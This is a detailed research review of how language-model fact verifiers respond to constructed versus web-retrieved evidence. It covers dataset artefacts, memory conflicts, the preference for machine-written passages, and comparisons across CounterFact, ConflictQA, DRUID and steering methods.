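MIRAGE assumes that accurate sources agree with one another and false ones don't. The test favoured this assumption because GPT-4o-mini edited the passages to introduce a variety of errors, and separately invented errors will seldom match. If a forger posts the same false date for the bridge on five websites, the copies agree, come from different domains and raise each other's scores, so they could pass as corroboration. The search for counter-evidence and the trust ratings offer some protection, but only if the search finds a good source.

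Relying on what the model learned in training also doesn't help with recent events, for which "not enough evidence" would be a better answer.

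## Why constructed evidence can carry artefacts

A language model or a set of rules generated most of the false passages in the experiments so far. The results apply to real pages only if the verifiers responded to the content of the passages rather than to how researchers made them.

Constructed passages always differ from web pages somehow, and many of the differences do no harm. ChatGPT might write "center" where the bridge operator writes "centre", but nobody expects that to change a verdict about an opening date. A difference is an artefact only if it comes from the construction of the test, is missing or much rarer in the material the test stands for, and changes the model's behaviour. Checking the last condition takes an experiment. Let $e$ be a passage with the suspected trace, and $e'$ a passage that says the same about the claim $c$ without it. The effect of the trace on a verdict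 $v$ is

$$\text{effect} = P(v \mid c, e) - P(v \mid c, e')$$

Suppose a verifier gives "true" a probability of 0.80 after a false sentence that nearly copies the claim, and 0.55 after the same falsehood in other words. The copying then accounts for 0.25. If both probabilities were 0.80, the copying would be a mere difference. (These numbers are invented.)

Whether a feature of constructed evidence is an artefact depends on what the test is meant to represent. Near-copies of the claim are unrealistic in a test that represents newspaper articles, but a test that represents social media users repeating a rumour should contain many of them. Artefacts can make a verifier seem more or less easily swayed by evidence than it would be on real pages.

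### Verdicts from the claim alone

The classic example of artefacts in fact-checking data involves the claims rather than the evidence. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT, an early language model, to predict FEVER verdicts from the claims alone. It was right 61.7% of the time, whereas always giving the same one of the three possible answers would have been right 33.3% of the time. The leading system from the FEVER competition, which read the evidence, was only about 8 points better than BERT.

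The crowd workers who wrote FEVER's false claims often used a negation. To find the give-away phrases, the researchers scored each phrase $w$ against each label $l$:

$$\text{LMI}(w, l) = p(w, l) \cdot \log \frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The logarithm is large when the phrase makes the label much more likely than usual. Multiplying by $p(w, l)$, the frequency with which the phrase and the label occur together, keeps rare phrases from reaching the top of the list by chance. "Did not" ranked first for the label "refutes". In the training data, 83% of its occurrences had that label, as did 90% in the development data, which researchers use for testing. "Refused to" and "failed to" predicted the label nearly as well.

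A model could have reached some of this accuracy by using world knowledge to identify false claims. To test this, the researchers trained another model twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the success seems to have come from phrases in the claims.

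*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports a similar result for a later model, RoBERTa, which scored 61.5% with the claim alone and 88.9% with the claim and evidence. On two sets of naturally occurring claims, RoBERTa did better with the claim alone than with the accompanying text, which in those sets was not evidence. Natural claims therefore contain cues as well. But if outlandish wording really is more common in false claims, a verifier that uses it has learned something about the world, and the cue isn't an artefact.

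These models had learned the cues from FEVER's training data. A chatbot not trained on FEVER has had less opportunity to learn that "did not" signals "refuted", so this artefact should matter less for most of the verifiers in recent studies, though it may still affect fine-tuned ones. The Llama model that Deng's group fine-tuned on FEVER in the usual way kept 89% of its accuracy when the sentences it had cited were removed, and cues in the claims could be part of the reason. For the other verifiers, the likelier problem is an artefact in the evidence that sways a model regardless of its training.

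### Four ways to make a false passage

The table shows how four common methods might produce support for the false claim that the Øresund Bridge opened in 1999. All the passages are invented.

| Method | Passage | Traces to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the claim | "The Øresund Bridge was inaugurated in 1999." | Word overlap, no source |
| Swap a date in a genuine account | "The last span went into place on 14 August 1999. King Carl Gustaf and Queen Margrethe opened the bridge on 1 July 1999." | Incoherence |
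| Fill a template | "The Øresund Bridge opened in 1999." | Complete word overlap, fit to one model's memory |
| Have a model write a passage | "The Øresund Bridge opened in 1999 after years of construction. The inauguration was a significant milestone for the region, further strengthening ties between Denmark and Sweden." | Prose that models favour, no hedging, fit to one model's memory |

Jaccard similarity measures word overlap by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in both together. The claim and its paraphrase share five words out of eight, which gives 0.63. The invented report of the two monarchs opening the bridge to traffic, from the start of the bridge example, also shares five words with the claim, but the two texts contain 23 distinct words, so the similarity is only 0.22. Negation, which Guan and colleagues used for true claims,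 produces a different artefact. Negating "The Øresund Bridge opened in 2000" gives "The Øresund Bridge did not open in 2000", a sentence that few real pages would contain, because a writer with the wrong year would just state that year.

The swapping method comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). Software finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaces every mention of that answer in the passage. The replacement can be a random answer of the same type, a name of chosen popularity, an alias of the original, or something of the wrong type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. Human raters found 98% of the original passages fluent, compared with 84% of those with a random answer of the same type and 16% of those with an answer of the wrong type.

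The fluency rating measured only whether the new answer fitted grammatically, so a fluent swap can still describe something impossible. In the bridge passage, the monarchs open the bridge six weeks before workers finish the span. A verifier could reject the passage without knowing the real date, and a forger would presumably have changed the other date as well.

Templates put a bare fact, such as "Thomas Ong, citizen of, Singapore", into a fixed sentence. Hagström and colleagues recast each item in CounterFact, a popular dataset of this kind, as a claim with evidence. The supporting evidence repeats the false claim, and the refuting evidence is the same sentence with the right answer.

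ConflictQA is the main example of passages written by a model. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask the model under test a question and have it write the background to its answer. They then change the answer, for instance by naming Jeff Dean instead of Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, and have ChatGPT make up a passage supporting the new answer. One of these passages describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the French government's website.

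Passages from all four methods are certain to be relevant, because the researcher made them to fit a particular claim or question. They also tend to state the answer without qualification. A verifier that handles such statements well may still misread a forecast or the royal household's photo caption.

A test set can also be fitted to one model's memory, which is easier to overlook. Xie's group discarded questions on which a model answered that it didn't know or changed its answer when shown its own background text. That left 8,027 questions from one source for Llama2-7B and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B, so the two models faced partly different tests. Reusing a set on another model creates a different problem, because a passage saying that the bridge opened in 1999 can contradict the first model's memory but agree with the second's. Hagström and colleagues point out that CounterFact's makers designed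 it to produce conflicts in a model called Pythia, while Llama 2 7B generated the claims in ConflictQA. They suggest this may explain why Pythia and Llama behaved so differently on the two sets.

### Swapped names and coherent passages

Longpre and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on memory. They trained T5, a model that generates its answers, on questions with retrieved passages and then tested it on passages with swapped answers. Their measure is the memorisation ratio:

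$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model still gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share on which it gives the substitute that replaced it in the passage. A version of T5 trained on search-engine questions rarely gave the substitute on more than half of the questions, and the ratio was higher for larger models.

Some of that reliance on memory came from the training rather than the passages. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the swaps with systems trained to read up to 100 passages per question. The ratio was 14.1% for a system trained with one passage and 3.6% for one trained and tested with 100. It was 1.5% for a system trained with 100 passages but tested with only one, so the number of passages during the test can't explain the difference. In training, a single passage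 contained the correct answer for only about half the questions, while 100 passages contained it for 89%. Training on passages that often lack the answer would encourage a model to fall back on memory.

Xie and colleagues tested eight general-purpose language models that had not gone through this training. When the only evidence was a passage with a swapped name, the models often kept their original answer despite instructions to use the passage. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2 were especially likely to do so. Given text in which London was the capital of the USA and the site of the Washington Monument, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." The same models readily followed coherent passages that ChatGPT had written. When they saw two such passages and none supporting their original answer, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM2.

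Someone who ran only the swapping test would have concluded that these models are robust against false evidence. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence, which is plausible, but their written passages also differed from the swapped ones in other ways. ChatGPT wrote them from scratch to argue for one answer, and a program removed any that did not clearly support it. Isolating coherence would require a swapped passage in which only the leftover details were corrected to fit the swap. In the bridge example, this would mean changing the date for the last span from August 1999 to an earlier month and keeping the rest of the sentence the same.

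Following a written passage is also sometimes the right response. ChatGPT's own answers were wrong on 44% of the questions from that source, and in some of those cases the opposing passage was true. For example, one passage correctly names the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, which ChatGPT had got wrong.

### Do models prefer machine-written prose?

In ordinary use, a false passage appears alongside genuine ones. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) describes a test in which each question came with two passages of about the same length, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one that a language model had written as background. The researchers kept only questions where the two passages led to different answers and exactly one answer was right.

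On questions from one dataset, GPT-4 answered 91% correctly when only the model-written passage was right and 18% when only the Wikipedia passage was right. It had answered every question in the second group correctly when given the Wikipedia passage alone. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models showed the same bias. They also favoured passages written by other models, though usually a little less than their own.

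A model's own passage tends to agree with its memory, which could explain the bias. The researchers checked this by selecting questions on which the model's answer without a passage differed from the answers in both passages. GPT-3.5 still chose the answer in its own passage 68% of the time and the answer in the retrieved passage 13% of the time. A model that gives one answer directly and another in an essay may well have both in memory, so this filter doesn't entirely remove the influence of memory. But GPT-3.5 chose in nearly the same proportions when Llama 2 had written the passage, so memory probably doesn't explain most of the bias.

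Two other explanations had more support. One is that the written passages shared more words with the question. On one dataset, their average Jaccard similarity to the question was 0.37, compared with 0.18 for the retrieved passages. The bias was generally stronger where this gap was wider. This is only a correlation, because the researchers found it hard to make a model answer a question without repeating its words. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) gives some support from a related task. It describes models trained to recognise duplicate questions that did worse than chance on pairs with scrambled word order, partly because they relied on shared words.

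The other explanation was that the models preferred complete passages. The passages they wrote were usually complete, whereas the Wikipedia passages were fragments of about 100 words. To test this, the researchers let the models write longer texts and cut those to the same length. GPT-3.5's preference for the model-written passages on one dataset fell from about 7 to 1 to about 3 to 1. Llama2-13B's fell from about 4 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. Cutting at the end of a sentence or in the middle made little difference, so the models seem to favour passages that make a complete point.

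Only the natural passages here were incomplete, because software had cut them up. Many real verifiers also cut up pages, so a forged paragraph short enough to stay whole may have an advantage over a long authentic article. The preference for complete passages would then carry over to the open web. A preference for model-written prose would also carry over if forgers use language models to write.

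The same preference may have affected another of Xie and colleagues' results. When they gave each model one passage that agreed with its memory and one that contradicted it, most models chose the remembered answer more than half the time, which the researchers call confirmation bias. But each model had written its own agreeing passage, while ChatGPT had written all the opposing ones. ChatGPT, the only model that had written both of its passages, had the lowest memorisation ratio of the eight on both sources of questions, at 43% and 50%, compared with 65% and 73% for GPT-4. Because the eight models differ in many other ways, this is only a hint that part of the apparent confirmation bias was a preference for familiar prose.

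### How absurd is the lie?

A constructed falsehood can also be too implausible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the plausibility of contradictory passages. They first established each model's existing answer by asking in several ways and keeping only consistent answers. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. If a model answered that a boulder had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible contradiction attributed them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and the implausible one attributed them to a dance party.

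GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was the newest of the six models. When it had to answer from its own knowledge and treat the passage as a distraction, its answer was correct, meaning consistent with what it had believed, 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. GPT-5.2 would therefore look fairly robust in a test that used only implausible contradictions and fragile in one that used only plausible ones. Wan and colleagues' forgeries shifted in the same direction, becoming more persuasive with revision.

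Memory still affected the models' answers when they were told to use only the passage. On that task, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its memory. Conflict made little difference when the models only had to copy a sentence from the passage.

The plausible passages in this experiment came from existing datasets, whereas GPT-4o had rewritten the implausible ones, so the two sets differed in authorship as well as plausibility. Sun, Bai and Dredze acknowledge that edited passages may contain artefacts. If models favour machine-written text, this difference should have made the implausible passages more persuasive, yet they misled GPT-5.2 much less than the plausible ones did. In that case, the real effect of plausibility may be larger than the measured effect.

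Only this experiment includes a recent model. Xie's group and *Blinded by Generated Contexts* tested no model released after 2023. The finding that models follow a coherent false passage has since held up with GPT-5 in Wan's experiment and with several 2026 models in Luo's. It is less certain that today's models would still dismiss a swapped name, or prefer machine-written prose by a similar margin.

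### Tests for artefacts

The simplest test for artefacts is to hide part of the input. If a verifier does well without the evidence, either the claims contain cues or the model learned the answers in training. Using claims about invented entities, or about events after the model's training, separates these explanations. If a model can tell genuine passages from fabricated ones when the claim is hidden, the passages contain some sign of fabrication, though it could be a legitimate one, such as an impossible order of events.

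Swapping the labels removes cues from the claims by design. In 2019, Schuster and colleagues took 239 FEVER pairs and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each, so that every claim was true according to one passage and false according to the other. Matching both claims with both passages made 956 pairs in total. For the bridge, the four combinations and their correct verdicts would be as follows.

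| Claim | Evidence gives 1 July 2000 | Evidence gives 14 August 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 2000. | Supported | Refuted |
| The bridge opened in 1999. | Refuted | Supported |

A model that ignores the evidence gives a claim the same verdict whether the evidence supports or contradicts it, so it is right exactly half the time. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on the original test to 58.3% on this one, and that of the best competition system fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports a similar drop for BERT, from 85.6% to 55.1%. Giving more weight in training to claims whose wording usually goes with the opposite verdict, such as true claims containing "did not", raised BERT's score on the new test by 3.3 points but lowered its score on the original by 1.6. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), a later dataset called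 VitaminC applies the same idea to evidence by pairing nearly identical passages, one supporting the claim and the other contradicting it.

The label-swapping test applies the evidence standard, which is a drawback when testing modern verifiers. A model that relies on its stored knowledge that the bridge opened in 2000 gets both verdicts in the right-hand column wrong and scores 50%, the same as blind guessing.

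To control for differences in style, one model can paraphrase both the operator's timeline and the forged report, at the same length and in the same tone, before the verifier sees either. If the verifier still treats the two differently, style is not the reason. This check would have been useful in Guan's experiment. However, paraphrasing also removes the publisher's own style, which a good verifier might have used.

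Constructed tests also need to control for the length of the evidence. Sun, Bai and Dredze added explanations to some contradictory passages and found that models followed them more. Because the explanations made the passages longer, they also tried repeating the original passage to the same length. When the task was to follow the passage, repetition worked at least as well as the explanations, so the improvement doesn't show that the models were persuaded by reasons.

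Finally, an entailment check tests whether a passage supports its intended answer. Xie and colleagues used a classifier for this, and it was right on 99% of the 200 examples they inspected. The check catches bad labels, but it can strengthen another artefact. A classifier passes blunt statements most easily, so the passages that remain may be even more direct than those the model first wrote.

A language model used as a checker can also apply the wrong standard. Sun, Bai and Dredze found that GPT-4o agreed less with human annotators than the annotators did with each other. In one case, it had to decide whether an answer matched the reference answer, that people can treat a toothache at home. It rejected a matching answer because the treatments, such as sandpaper and motor oil, were dangerous. A checker that does this might remove the most blatant fabrications from a test and leave only the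 plausible ones.

### A checked construction

In *ECON*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024) built several of these checks into their method. They used Llama-3-70B to generate alternative answers to existing questions and a passage for each answer. They kept a passage only if a classifier labelled it as entailing the intended answer and a language model could derive that answer from it. Three people then labelled each of 200 passage pairs as conflicting or not. The automatic labels matched the majority label 92% of the time, and most errors came from ambiguous questions, such as who was president of the United States with no year given.

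The researchers also tested whether a model does better on text it wrote itself. They repeated the evaluation with passages written by Claude 3 Sonnet and found no significant advantage for the model that generated them.

Language models rarely reported a conflict where there was none, but they missed many real ones. With sentence-length evidence, 92% of the conflicts GPT-4 reported were real, but it found only 66% of those present. Mixtral, an open model, found 23%. In passages built from four facts each, Claude 3 Sonnet detected 73% of conflicts over a single fact and 99% of conflicts over three.

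The study also measures an artefact of editing. The researchers changed a passage just enough to make it support a different answer, then paired it with either the original or a separately written passage that agreed with the original. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of two models noticed the conflict.

| Pair of passages | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Written separately | 74.0 | 68.5 |
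| Edited passage and its original | 80.0 | 79.6 |
| Edited passage and a separate one | 73.6 | 71.9 |

The last two rows used the same edited passage, so odd wording in it can't explain the higher score in the middle row. The conflict was easier to see because everything else in the two texts matched. Two websites that disagree about the bridge will seldom match so closely, so tests made of lightly edited pairs probably overstate how well models notice conflicts on the web.

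Cheng and colleagues then gave two Claude 3 models 120 questions with conflicting passages. Sonnet picked a side without a reasonable explanation in 24% of cases, and the weaker Haiku in 38%. Both did so more often when they already believed one of the answers. Few responses weighed the reliability of the evidence, but the models had little to judge it by, because the passages had passed every check yet were still short, anonymous texts with no publisher or date.

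### The case for constructed evidence

Constructed evidence is easier to label reliably than natural evidence. When Ge and colleagues looked for conflicts among real web pages, human annotators confirmed fewer than half of those that GPT-4 had found. Cheng's group made each passage to support a particular answer, so they already knew its intended label. Researchers can also easily construct thousands of examples of something rare, including kinds of forgery that nobody has yet put online.

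Constructed evidence also gives researchers control over leaked answers, because an invented passage contains only what they put in it. If fact-checkers have already judged a claim, a web search for it may well return their article, and a verifier can then copy the verdict without weighing any evidence.

Constructed evidence also lets researchers change one factor at a time. No search will return two copies of the same article about the bridge that differ only in the opening date, or only in the publisher's name. On real pages, source, length and wording tend to vary together, so without such pairs it is hard to tell which of them led a verifier to reject a page. Hagström and colleagues say that the correlations in their own study of web evidence give no information about causes.

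Matched pairs can start from real text. Chen, Zhang and Choi altered Wikipedia passages to say that a team "did not win", "might win" or "will win" its division, which removes the support for the original answer without supporting another. Models often still gave the original answer with high confidence. For the bridge, the equivalent change is from "opened in 1999" to "will open in 1999", as an honest but over-optimistic article from 1997 might have put it. Such an experiment can show that a verifier mistakes a forecast for a report, but finding out how often that matters requires counting the forecasts among the pages that searches return.

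## How evidence found on the web differs from constructed evidence

Hagström and colleagues made a similar count when they built DRUID in 2024, but of properties other than forecasts. The dataset pairs 1,329 claims with 5,490 passages from the web. Two crowd workers read each passage and recorded whether it was relevant to the claim and which side it took. Their agreement was 0.71 overall, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.50 for claims from FactCheckNI, a fact-checking site in Northern Ireland. Evidence from the web is harder to label than a sentence written to support a given answer.

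The claims came from fact-checking organisations in several countries and from a collection of territorial disputes, such as whether Sapodilla Cay belongs to Guatemala. The researchers balanced true, false and half-true claims as far as the available claims allowed and left out any that mentioned a photo or a video.

### What the searches returned

| Relation to the claim | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
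| Refutes it | 1,760 | 32% |
| Supports it | 909 | 17% |
| Insufficient, leaning towards refutation | 557 | 10% |
| Insufficient, contradicts itself | 410 | 7% |
| Insufficient, neutral | 1,078 | 20% |
| Insufficient, leaning towards support | 685 | 12% |
| Irrelevant | 91 | 2% |

Half of the passages in DRUID were on the topic but did not settle the claim. CounterFact and ConflictQA, the two constructed sets, contain no such passages, because every passage in them is meant to support or refute a claim. A verifier that never answers "not enough evidence" is therefore not penalised on those sets. On DRUID, Llama 3.1 8B gave that answer for 60% of the roughly 2,000 insufficient passages in the published count, while Pythia 6.9B gave it for 1%.

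The passages also often disagreed with each other. For 451 of the claims, or 34%, at least one passage supported the claim and at least one refuted it. The share ranged from 18% for the territorial disputes to 51% for claims from the American site Check Your Fact. Ge's group found conflicts for only 19% of their claims. DRUID's rate is probably higher in part because each claim came with the fact-checkers' own summary, which nearly always supports or refutes the claim. If the claim was false, one supporting passage was then enough to create a conflict.

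The researchers used software to measure other properties of the passages in all three sets.

| Average or share | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the claim, in characters | 45 | 44 | 89 |
| Length of the evidence, in characters | 45 | 570 | 745 |
| Jaccard similarity of claim and evidence | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Claim's words that reappear in the evidence | 93% | 76% | 66% |
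| Claim's names that reappear in the evidence | 75% | 69% | 56% |
| Passages with a hedging word | 0.06% | 15% | 37% |
| Passages that refer to an outside source | 0% | 27% | 41% |
| Perplexity for Llama | 173 | 7.6 | 16 |
| Passages that settle the claim | all | all | 49% |

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. CounterFact's passages are single sentences such as "Yahoo! Screen is owned by Sony", and their perplexity under Llama was about ten times that of text from the web. ConflictQA's passages had lower perplexity than web text. Language models wrote many of them, which fits the earlier finding that models favour machine-written prose.

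CounterFact differs from the web on almost every row, but ConflictQA is much closer. Its Jaccard similarity is even slightly lower than DRUID's. Some of the remaining differences are partly due to passage length, because a longer passage is more likely to contain any given word. If hedging words were spread evenly through the text, lengthening ConflictQA's passages to match DRUID's would raise the share with a hedge from 15% to about 20%. DRUID's share is 37%, so writers on the web do seem to hedge more. A separate count of hedging phrases gives 40% for ConflictQA and 52% for DRUID, but length alone would account for most of that difference.

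### How natural is DRUID?

People wrote DRUID's passages for their own reasons, but the researchers' software chose which ones to keep. It deleted sentences that nearly repeated the claim, because the re-ranker otherwise tended to pick passages that did little more than repeat it. Real pages therefore repeat claims more often than DRUID suggests, and part of the gap in word overlap between DRUID and constructed evidence comes from this filter. A verifier on the open web without such a filter would probably retrieve more near-copies of the claim, even when the claim is a rumour.

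Fact-checking sites also supplied a large share of DRUID's passages, 41% compared with 14% in DRUID+, a larger unlabelled collection with up to 40 passages per claim. Half of DRUID's passages appeared after the claim, so many could report an existing verdict. The word "false" occurs in 9% of DRUID's passages and 0.1% of ConflictQA's. However, the researchers made sure at least two passages per claim were older than the claim, so others can test verifiers without leaked verdicts.

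Deliberate deception seems to be uncommon in DRUID. Only 3.5% of the passages came from sites that Media Bias/Fact Check lists as questionable, conspiracy or satire, although another 26% came from sources it didn't cover. DRUID therefore mostly tests how verifiers handle messy evidence, such as fragments of longer pages, passages on a related topic and articles that quote a rumour before rejecting it. It can't show how a verifier would treat a skilful forgery like those in MisBelief.

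### Following the evidence, or moving away from it

Hagström and colleagues gave Llama and Pythia each claim with and without a passage, and scored the change in the models' probabilities with their measure of accumulated context usage. On the constructed sets, both models used supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence. Refuting evidence often produced a negative score, meaning that the probabilities moved away from the verdict the passage supported. The researchers call this "context repulsion". They rarely saw it on DRUID, where the scores for supporting evidence were also lower.

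The table gives the percentage of the models' verdicts that agreed with the passage, first without the passage and then with it, based on the published counts.

| Model and set | Refuting evidence: "false" | Supporting evidence: "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, CounterFact | 97 → 72 | 3 → 74 |
| Llama, ConflictQA | 29 → 13 | 71 → 96 |
| Llama, DRUID | 92 → 87 | 41 → 55 |
| Pythia, CounterFact | 40 → 16 | 60 → 59 |
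| Pythia, ConflictQA | 26 → 2 | 74 → 99 |
| Pythia, DRUID | 75 → 69 | 64 → 90 |

Refuting evidence made "false" less common in every row, including the two for DRUID. The share fell by 5 and 6 percentage points on DRUID, and by 16 to 26 on the constructed sets. The difference the researchers report is real, but on these counts it is a difference of degree.

The two models also moved away from "false" for different reasons. Llama rarely switched to "true" after reading a refutation. It almost never did so on CounterFact, where the lost "false" verdicts became "None", the answer for insufficient evidence. This is partly because of how the passages refute claims. For example, "Danish Outdoor Council is headquartered in Copenhagen" refutes the claim that it is headquartered in Perth only if an organisation has a single headquarters. Llama's prompt may also have encouraged the shift. Without a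 passage, Llama was asked whether the claim was true, but with a passage it was asked whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim. That change might lead a cautious reader to answer "None" more often too.

Pythia on ConflictQA is a worse case. It answered "true" to 97% of the claims when the passage refuted them and to 99% when the passage supported them. Its high score for using supporting evidence there therefore mostly reflects a tendency to answer "true" whenever it is given a passage.

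Wrong labels in the constructed sets may account for some of the apparent repulsion. One ConflictQA claim is that the village of Domašov is in the Czech Republic. The passage labelled as supporting it lists the countries where a religious organisation has communities, and never mentions Domašov. Llama sensibly moved towards "None" and received a negative score. Another claim is that Canada's women's field hockey team plays field hockey, and the "refuting" passage says that the team also plays football. Llama became much less sure of the claim and received a positive score. The researchers picked these examples by hand to show high and low scores, so the examples don't show how common wrong labels are.

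One supporting passage in DRUID contains a sentence that nobody constructing such a passage would be likely to write. The passage, from a fact-checking article, confirms that carbon dioxide is rising faster than at any time in the past 50,000 years, then ends with the question "So what sparked this claim?" When Llama was given the passage, its probability for "true" fell from 0.67 to 0.26. Many articles that debunk a claim open with similar wording, which may have misled the model.

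### The prompt changes the comparison

Hagström and colleagues conclude that constructed sets inflate context use, but whether they do so on average depends on the prompt. They tried around 21 prompts and kept the ones that produced the most context use on 390 pairs from DRUID. The selected prompts contained three worked examples, and the researchers also tested a plain prompt with none. Each score in the following table is the sum of the three changes in probability instead of their average, so scores run from −3 to 3.

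| Model and prompt | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, tuned prompt | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Llama, plain prompt | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Pythia, tuned prompt | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Pythia, plain prompt | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Llama's context use was highest on DRUID with the tuned prompt but lowest there with the plain one. The researchers tuned the prompts on DRUID and used them for all three sets, which favours DRUID, so the plain prompt is probably the fairer comparison. Its results support their conclusion for both models. But DRUID's averages also include all the insufficient passages, which the other sets lack, so a low average there could mostly reflect a failure to abstain rather than how naturally the passages were written.

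The researchers next checked which properties of a passage were associated with higher context use. On ConflictQA, the best predictor for supporting evidence was word overlap with the claim. On DRUID, overlap and references to outside sources both predicted very little. Llama followed long refuting passages less than short ones on both datasets. The clearest pattern on DRUID was that both models followed refutations from fact-checking sites more than other refutations, perhaps because such articles address the claim directly and state their verdict firmly. Because these sites supplied so many of the passages, this preference may also help explain why the models seldom moved away from DRUID's refuting evidence.

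ConflictQA alone might suggest that forged evidence is more likely to persuade a model when it repeats the claim's words, and that defenders should watch for such repetition. DRUID does not support this, though its filter had removed the sentences that overlapped most with the claim.

### Are memory conflicts rare?

A main argument against constructed tests is that they exaggerate memory conflicts, which Hagström and colleagues describe as rare in retrieved text. As support, they report that Llama had a memory conflict with 97.41% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact, 71.16% of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA and 58.09% of the supporting evidence in DRUID. The DRUID rate is the lowest of the three, but conflicts with more than half of the supporting evidence are not rare.

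Each of those figures is the higher of two rates for its set. The complete figures for Llama, in per cent, look quite different.

| Set | Supporting evidence | Refuting evidence | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 97.4 | 2.6 | 50.0 |
| ConflictQA | 28.8 | 71.2 | 50.0 |
| DRUID | 58.1 | 7.1 | 24.5 |

The 50% in the last column follows from the design of the constructed sets and does not depend on what Llama knows. Every claim has one supporting passage and one refuting passage, so one of the two must disagree with whatever verdict the model gives without evidence.

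For DRUID, the combined rate is about a quarter of the passages that take a clear side, and 12% of all passages, including the insufficient and irrelevant ones. For Pythia, the rates are 29% and 14%. These rates justify "less common" but not "rare".

DRUID's conflict rates also depend on Llama's tendency to answer "false". Without evidence, it gave that answer for 80% of the passages that take a side, so its answers seldom conflicted with refuting passages and often conflicted with supporting ones. Some of those "false" answers were probably guesses. Claims that fact-checkers examine are often false, and a model could pick that up from a claim's style without knowing anything about its subject. Calling a wrong guess a "memory" conflict overstates what the model remembers.

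The rate matters for predicting a verifier's overall accuracy. If $r$ is the share of passages that conflict with memory, $a_c$ the accuracy on those passages and $a_n$ the accuracy on the rest, then

$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a_c + (1 - r)\,a_n$$

If a verifier is right 40% of the time when there is a conflict and 90% of the time when there isn't (invented figures), it would score 65% on a test in which half the passages conflict, but 84% at DRUID's conflict rate of 12%. The constructed test would underestimate accuracy in ordinary use, though it could still be right about $a_c$, the accuracy under conflict, which is what someone worried about forgeries needs to know. An exaggerated conflict rate is easy to correct by reweighting the two accuracies. A value of $a_c$ that holds only for artificial sentences is a bigger problem, because reweighting can't fix it.

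### What DRUID leaves mixed together

DRUID's claims differ from the constructed ones as much as its evidence does. A CounterFact claim gives a wrong value for a simple fact, such as a company's owner. DRUID's claims are typically longer, disputed and harder to judge. When Llama behaves differently on the two sets, the cause could be the passage, the claim or the combination. To separate these causes, researchers would need to hold the claims fixed by testing Llama on DRUID's claims with both constructed and retrieved evidence.

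Another weakness is that the experiment used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024 and Pythia 6.9B from 2023. Their results differ so much that it would be rash to extend them to the large models that people use as verifiers in 2026. DRUID contains 451 claims with evidence on both sides, but the experiment gave the models only one passage at a time, so it doesn't show how they resolve a disagreement between pages.

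### Seven ways to steer a model

For CUB, the benchmark whose binary score appeared earlier, a team again led by Hagström tested more and larger models. They tested 11, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1, with seven techniques for making a model use its evidence better. One technique selects the best of about a dozen prompts. Another, "multi-agent", has the model check whether the passage is relevant and whether its own answer follows from it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on good, conflicting, irrelevant and missing passages. PH3 switches off some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words, and has two versions, one favouring the passage and the other favouring memory. COIECD and ACD change how the model picks its next word by comparing its probabilities with and without the passage. COIECD tries to detect a conflict and resolve it in favour of the passage,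 while ACD aims to protect the model from irrelevant text.

The benchmark uses CounterFact, DRUID and Natural Questions (NQ), a set of search-engine questions with passages from Wikipedia. The researchers created the conflicting NQ cases by replacing the right answer in a real passage with a wrong one. In one passage, they changed the founding year of the Lupus Foundation of America from 1977 to 1967. These cases fall between constructed evidence and evidence found on the web, because the text is natural but the conflict is constructed.

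The table shows by how many percentage points each technique raised or lowered the binary score on conflicting passages. Each figure is an average, calculated from the published scores, across the models to which the researchers applied that technique.

| Technique | Models | CounterFact | NQ | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompt | 11 | +51 | 0 | 0 |
| PH3, favouring the passage | 6 | +35 | −1 | +8 |
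| Fine-tuning | 8 | +22 | +2 | −19 |
| Multi-agent | 6 | +4 | −8 | 0 |
| COIECD | 8 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| PH3, favouring memory | 6 | −19 | −9 | −1 |
| ACD | 8 | −36 | −5 | −2 |

Every large gain on CounterFact shrinks or disappears on NQ and DRUID, and fine-tuning changes from clearly helping to clearly hurting. The large losses shrink too, so CounterFact seems to be unusually sensitive to interventions of any kind. Lack of room for improvement can't explain the missing gains, because the models' average score before any technique was applied was 46 on CounterFact, 56 on NQ and 36 on DRUID.

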